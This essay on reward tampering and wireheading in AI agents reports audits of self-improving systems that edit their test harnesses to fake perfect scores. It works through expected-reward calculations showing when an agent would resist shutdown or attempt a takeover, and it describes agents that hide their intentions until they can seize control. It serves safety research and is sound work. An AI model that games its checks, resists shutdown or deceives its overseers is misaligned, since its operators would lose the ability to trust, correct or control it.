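In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) examined public records from five self-improving systems. A harness is the code that runs a language model, tests it and records its results. In their illustration of tampering, two lines in an otherwise useful edit replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the result is saved. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to look for tampering in each round of changes.

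| System | Rounds with at least one finding | Findings per round |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 |

These percentages cover more than wireheading, because Wang and colleagues also count failures such as using files without authorisation or losing track of which version produced a result. A change can count as tampering even if it was accidental and brought no benefit.

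In a test with planted edits, the auditor found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. With a 6.3% chance of flagging each harmless edit, it would report at least one false finding in about 48% of rounds that contained ten of them. The real figure is probably lower, because the researchers designed the test's harmless edits to resemble tampering.

The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but Wang and colleagues also found that tampering often persisted through repeated self-improvement in the ancestry of a system's best agent.

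*Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite the mechanism that generates their future modifications. The audit found tampering in a larger share of its rounds but made fewer findings per round, so it does not settle whether giving a system more control over its own improvement makes tampering worse.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on an agent's whole line of descendants. This could favour agents that are good at improving themselves, but also agents that pass on a trick for inflating scores.

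### A system in which reward hacking fell

Self-improvement does not always increase reward hacking. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system at Weco AI that rewrites an AI research agent. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for an agent the system had discovered. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years had a rate of 39%.

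The agents see a public score while they work, but the system accepts or rejects each rewrite by a private score on data that the agents never see. If an exploit raised an agent's public score from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered its private score from 0.70 to 0.60, the system would reject it, even though selecting on the public score would have kept it.

Zhang and colleagues had also hidden their check, but it relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. The private data in the Weco system came from outside the agent. This difference may explain Weco's better result, and it suggests that hiding a scoring rule does little good if the agent controls the rule's input.

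The fall in reward hacking comes from comparing agents within one run, so it could have other causes, such as better search methods. A rate of 32% is still high. Srikanth and colleagues did not select directly for less reward hacking, so a later rewrite that improved the private score could reverse the fall.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a safeguard that works for one version of a system may fail after the system revises itself. It treats whether safeguards last through repeated revisions as an open research problem.

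Researchers could test Yudkowsky's account more directly by planting two faults, one in each of two copies of the same agent. One copy would start with too high a rating for one of its routines. The other would have a high logged score as its final goal, whatever the quality of the work. Each copy would then rewrite itself for 50 rounds, with nobody selecting among the results.

If Yudkowsky's reasoning and the objection to it are both right, the agent should usually remove the inflated rating and keep the goal of a high score. If it removes both faults, the language model's training probably gave it other goals that overrode the planted one. If it keeps both, it probably isn't checking its own design in the way Yudkowsky expected.

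## Whether an agent with this failure would be inert or dangerous

An agent that values only its indicator, and has set it as high as it will go, may have nothing left to do. If the weather AI's counter stops at 1,000 and already reads 1,000, the AI gains nothing by raising the air pressure or by harming anyone. Some people therefore expect such an agent to become inert, while others expect it to defend the counter no matter how much it harms everyone else.

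### Why it might stop

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argued that such an agent would be inert in a tongue-in-cheek tweet, quoted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. He wrote that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function", and called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*.

A later essay, *The Lebowski Theorem*, applies the remark to an AI that scores itself by counting smiles. An AI capable of covering the solar system with microscopic smiling faces to raise its score could more quickly and safely send itself fake camera images of smiles, or bribe somebody to change its code.

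A failure similar to wireheading often made Lenat's program Eurisko inert. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) quotes Lenat's account of leaving the program running overnight and often finding it "dead" in the morning. It had changed its rules so that making no errors counted for as much as making discoveries. It could then meet its new goal perfectly by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

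In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger include self-inflicted wireheading among the ways an AI might halt. They think the risk accumulates each time an AI rewrites itself, but that an AI is unlikely to halt after gaining global power. They also say the AI might instead build bigger and bigger blocks of memory to hold a higher reward.

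Bach's remark compares the effort of hacking the reward with the effort of doing the task, but leaves out the effort of keeping the hack in place. Eurisko's new goal gave it no reason to stop Lenat from restarting it in the morning. The simulated agent in Aslanides's maze didn't have to protect its hack either, because nothing in the maze could change its sensors back. A real AI would have operators who wanted it to work, so they would have reason to undo the hack.

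### A counter with room for a larger number

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined an AI that people reward by pressing a button when it pleases them. Such an AI might fill the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward.

A stored number can always be made larger if there is more memory to hold it. In the maze simulation, Aslanides capped the reward at about 10¹⁶ because that is the largest whole number the program's language, JavaScript, can safely handle. An agent able to add memory could exceed such a limit. A counter with n bits can hold whole numbers up to 2ⁿ − 1, so one more bit roughly doubles the maximum and ten more multiply it by about 1,000. An agent that values the size of the number therefore always gains from more memory, and it could convert planets into memory.

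An agent that only wants its counter to show its maximum value has no such reason to expand, since a one-bit counter would satisfy it equally well. Designers can also limit the reward at each step, say to between 0 and 1, so that a larger counter adds no reward. But the agent can still increase its total reward by collecting it for longer.

### Holding on to a reward of 1

Suppose an agent has taken control of its reward and gives itself the maximum of 1 at every step. After each step, there is a 99% chance that it stays in control and a 1% chance that its operators shut it down for good. Its expected total reward is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

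If the agent could raise its chance of staying in control from 99% to 99.9% per step, its expected total reward would be 1/(1 − 0.999), or 1,000. Its reward at each step could not rise, but it would last ten times as long on average. Raising the chance to 99.99% would bring the total to 10,000. Each increase in the chance is smaller than the last but adds more reward.

The agent would give up a lot of immediate reward to protect itself from shutdown. Suppose it earns nothing while it builds defences that would raise its chance of surviving each step to 99.9%, and still faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step of the work. If the work takes 100 steps, the agent has about a 37% chance of finishing. Its expected total reward is then about 366, compared with 100 for sitting still. Building would remain the better choice for up to 229 steps.

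Cohen and Hutter argue in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, that an agent would never stop trying to secure its reward. Once their agent has learned that its reward is the number its camera records, it keeps trying to make it more likely that the camera will record a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or people might damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce that risk. It would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth, and if it won, people would have none left to live on.

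Others have reached similar conclusions by considering what the agent needs to keep running. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the agent's computer needs electricity and replacement parts, and securing these might mean controlling much of the economy.

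An agent willing to fake its reward has no reason to fake its security as well, unless it values feeling safe. Editing its estimate of the risk to zero would be much easier than fortifying a camera, but by the agent's present estimate, the camera would be just as exposed after the edit.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The total of 1,000 assumes that the agent cares about every future step equally. An agent that looks less far ahead gains much less from safety. Suppose an agent can make one attempt to seize its power supply. If it succeeds, its chance of staying in control at each step rises from 99% to 99.9%. If it fails, its operators shut it down immediately and it gets no reward. The last column shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile.

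| Which rewards the agent counts | Expected total at 99% | Expected total at 99.9% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This step only | 1 | 1 | Never worthwhile |
| The next 10 steps | 9.6 | 10.0 | 96% |
| The next 100 steps | 63 | 95 | 67% |
| Every step, each worth 10% less than the one before | 9.2 | 9.9 | 93% |
| Every step, each worth 1% less than the one before | 50 | 91 | 55% |
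| Every step equally | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

An agent that cares only about the present level of its indicator belongs in the top row, because once the indicator is at its maximum, it has no reason to care what happens afterward. At the other extreme, an agent that values its total reward over an unlimited future would attempt a takeover even if it expected a 90% chance of failure.

Discounting works much like a time limit. If each step's reward counts for 10% less than the one before, the agent can never expect more in total than 10 times the maximum reward for a single step, even with perfect safety, so it has little to gain from a gamble.

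The effect of a cap also depends on whether it applies to the whole episode or to each step. In Metoyer's study, it applied to the whole episode, so an agent could not exceed it by lasting longer. With a cap of 1 per step, the total can keep growing for as long as the agent lasts.

The reward-seeker that Redwood Research describes wants reward only on the current episode, and Hacker-Opus showed no sign of wanting reward beyond that. This is reassuring if episodes are short. But developers increasingly give AI agents tasks that take days, and an agent whose episode lasts a million steps would be close to the bottom row.

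### When any gain is enough

A short horizon makes an agent unwilling to take risks to improve its security, but the agent may still improve it when doing so is safe. Every agent in the table except the one in the top row would accept the rise to 99.9% if it involved no risk or other loss.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general problem infrastructure profusion, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for some goal, at people's expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, gives Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. After it has apparently made them, it can still become slightly more certain that there are ten, and by its own standard that is always better than stopping.

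Bostrom first presents wireheading as a case of satisfying a goal in a way its designers did not foresee, and then uses a wireheading AI to introduce infrastructure profusion. The reasoning about paperclips also applies to an agent whose counter already reads its maximum. If the agent is 99.99% sure that the reading is secure, it can still build another guard or backup, and unlike a person, it has no other goals to compete for its time.

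The notes also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of this kind project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker argues that being smart is different from wanting to dominate anyone. That is a fair reply to people who think an intelligent machine must want power, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, whose paperclip maker wants power only to make sure it has its ten paperclips.

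A more promising reply is that expansion could eventually make the indicator less secure. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an AI spread across a galaxy to have trouble controlling its distant parts, because messages travel slowly and those parts might rebel. But it is less plausible that expansion would start to threaten the indicator before the agent had taken resources that people need.

Designers might also give the agent a goal that is easier to finish, such as being 95% sure that its counter is safe. The agent would then have no reason to seek more certainty than that, but it would also have no reason to choose a modest plan over one that seizes every power station, since both meet the target. It would be safe only if its designers also made it prefer plans that use less effort or disturb less of the world.

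### Waiting before it tampers

The agent may be most dangerous before it takes control of its reward. A commenter under *The Lebowski Theorem* pointed out that an AI that only hacks its reward "will be turned off in a few days". If it first builds another AI to protect and maximise its reward, it can enjoy the maximum until the sun burns out. The original AI might then be as idle as Bach expects, while the second AI keeps working to protect the reward.

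*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a more patient agent. It realises that its operators would stop the tampering if they noticed it, so it hides its intentions until it has a workable plan to take over. Because the rewards after a takeover would be so much greater, it may care about earlier rewards only as a way to avoid suspicion.

An agent like this behaves well while it is weak. Open tampering is more likely to come from an agent that looks only a short way ahead or has not thought about what its operators would do.

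### Inertness as a safety feature

If a reward-seeking AI tended to stop once it had its reward, designers could deliberately leave the reward counter easy to reach. An AI that was becoming dangerously capable would find the counter, overwrite it and stop trying to become more capable. Research that made tampering harder would then remove a useful safeguard.

The counter would tempt an AI that wanted reward, but not one that wanted, for example, to enclose the Earth in an iron shell. An AI that wanted reward for as long as possible might also leave the counter alone until it was safe from its operators, so the safeguard would work best on the least dangerous agents.

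Developers are also unlikely to leave an inert AI as it is. Yampolskiy observes that nobody would have a reason to fund machines that did not do what people asked. Developers would presumably fix the fault and try again.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra in which developers repeatedly catch an AI named Alex misbehaving and train it to stop. Alex learns to avoid whatever they might catch, until they no longer see any misbehaviour. If the same thing happened with wireheading, repeated fixes would remove the agents that tampered immediately but leave those that waited.

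Yampolskiy suggests that among many competing machines of human ability or below, those that wirehead would stagnate while the others went on improving. This would not apply to a superintelligence with no rivals.

A powerful AI could also be dangerous if it stopped. Turchin and Denkenberger note that if an AI ran the world's critical infrastructure, everything it controlled would stop with it, including any protection against other AIs. Military drones might keep operating without supervision and start wars.

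### Giving an AI the reward it wants

Redwood Research proposes using the same idea more deliberately. If an AI wants something developers can easily provide, such as a high score, they should provide it as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. The AI then has less to gain from a takeover and more to lose by getting caught.

In Redwood Research's version of the Alex story, Alex would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% risk of getting 0. Developers promise Alex that reward at the end of each task, plus a small bonus for good work. They use the reward to calculate an update to the model but do not apply the update to the copy in use. The developers give up very little under this arrangement, provided Alex does not mind which copy changes.

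The promise has to be believable. If all of an AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy, it should attempt a takeover only when its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep the promise. That threshold is about 89% when the AI is 90% confident and about 50% when it is 50% confident.

Developers must also find out what the AI wants. Redwood Research tried this with Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences. In one of two trials, it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task. It might have had no hidden preferences, or it might have concealed them because it thought admitting to them would look bad.

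Meeting an AI's easily satisfied wants could also let worse ones determine its behavior. If 90% of an AI's motivation came from wanting a high score and 10% from wanting long-term power, guaranteeing its score might lead it to devote itself to power. The AI might also put less effort into its work, though developers could test for that before using the method widely.

A related proposal, Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, would give a model a mild interest in its score before reinforcement learning begins. If flawed tasks then reward cheating, training might strengthen this interest instead of something more dangerous, as a dam's spillway carries off excess water. Developers would satisfy the interest once the model was in use. *Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* argues that even if this failed to stop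 the cheating, the model would probably be relatively benign.

Redwood Research does not expect satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants to work indefinitely. An AI vastly more powerful than humanity might put its chance of a successful takeover at 99.9%, which is high enough for it to attempt one even if it trusts its developers completely.
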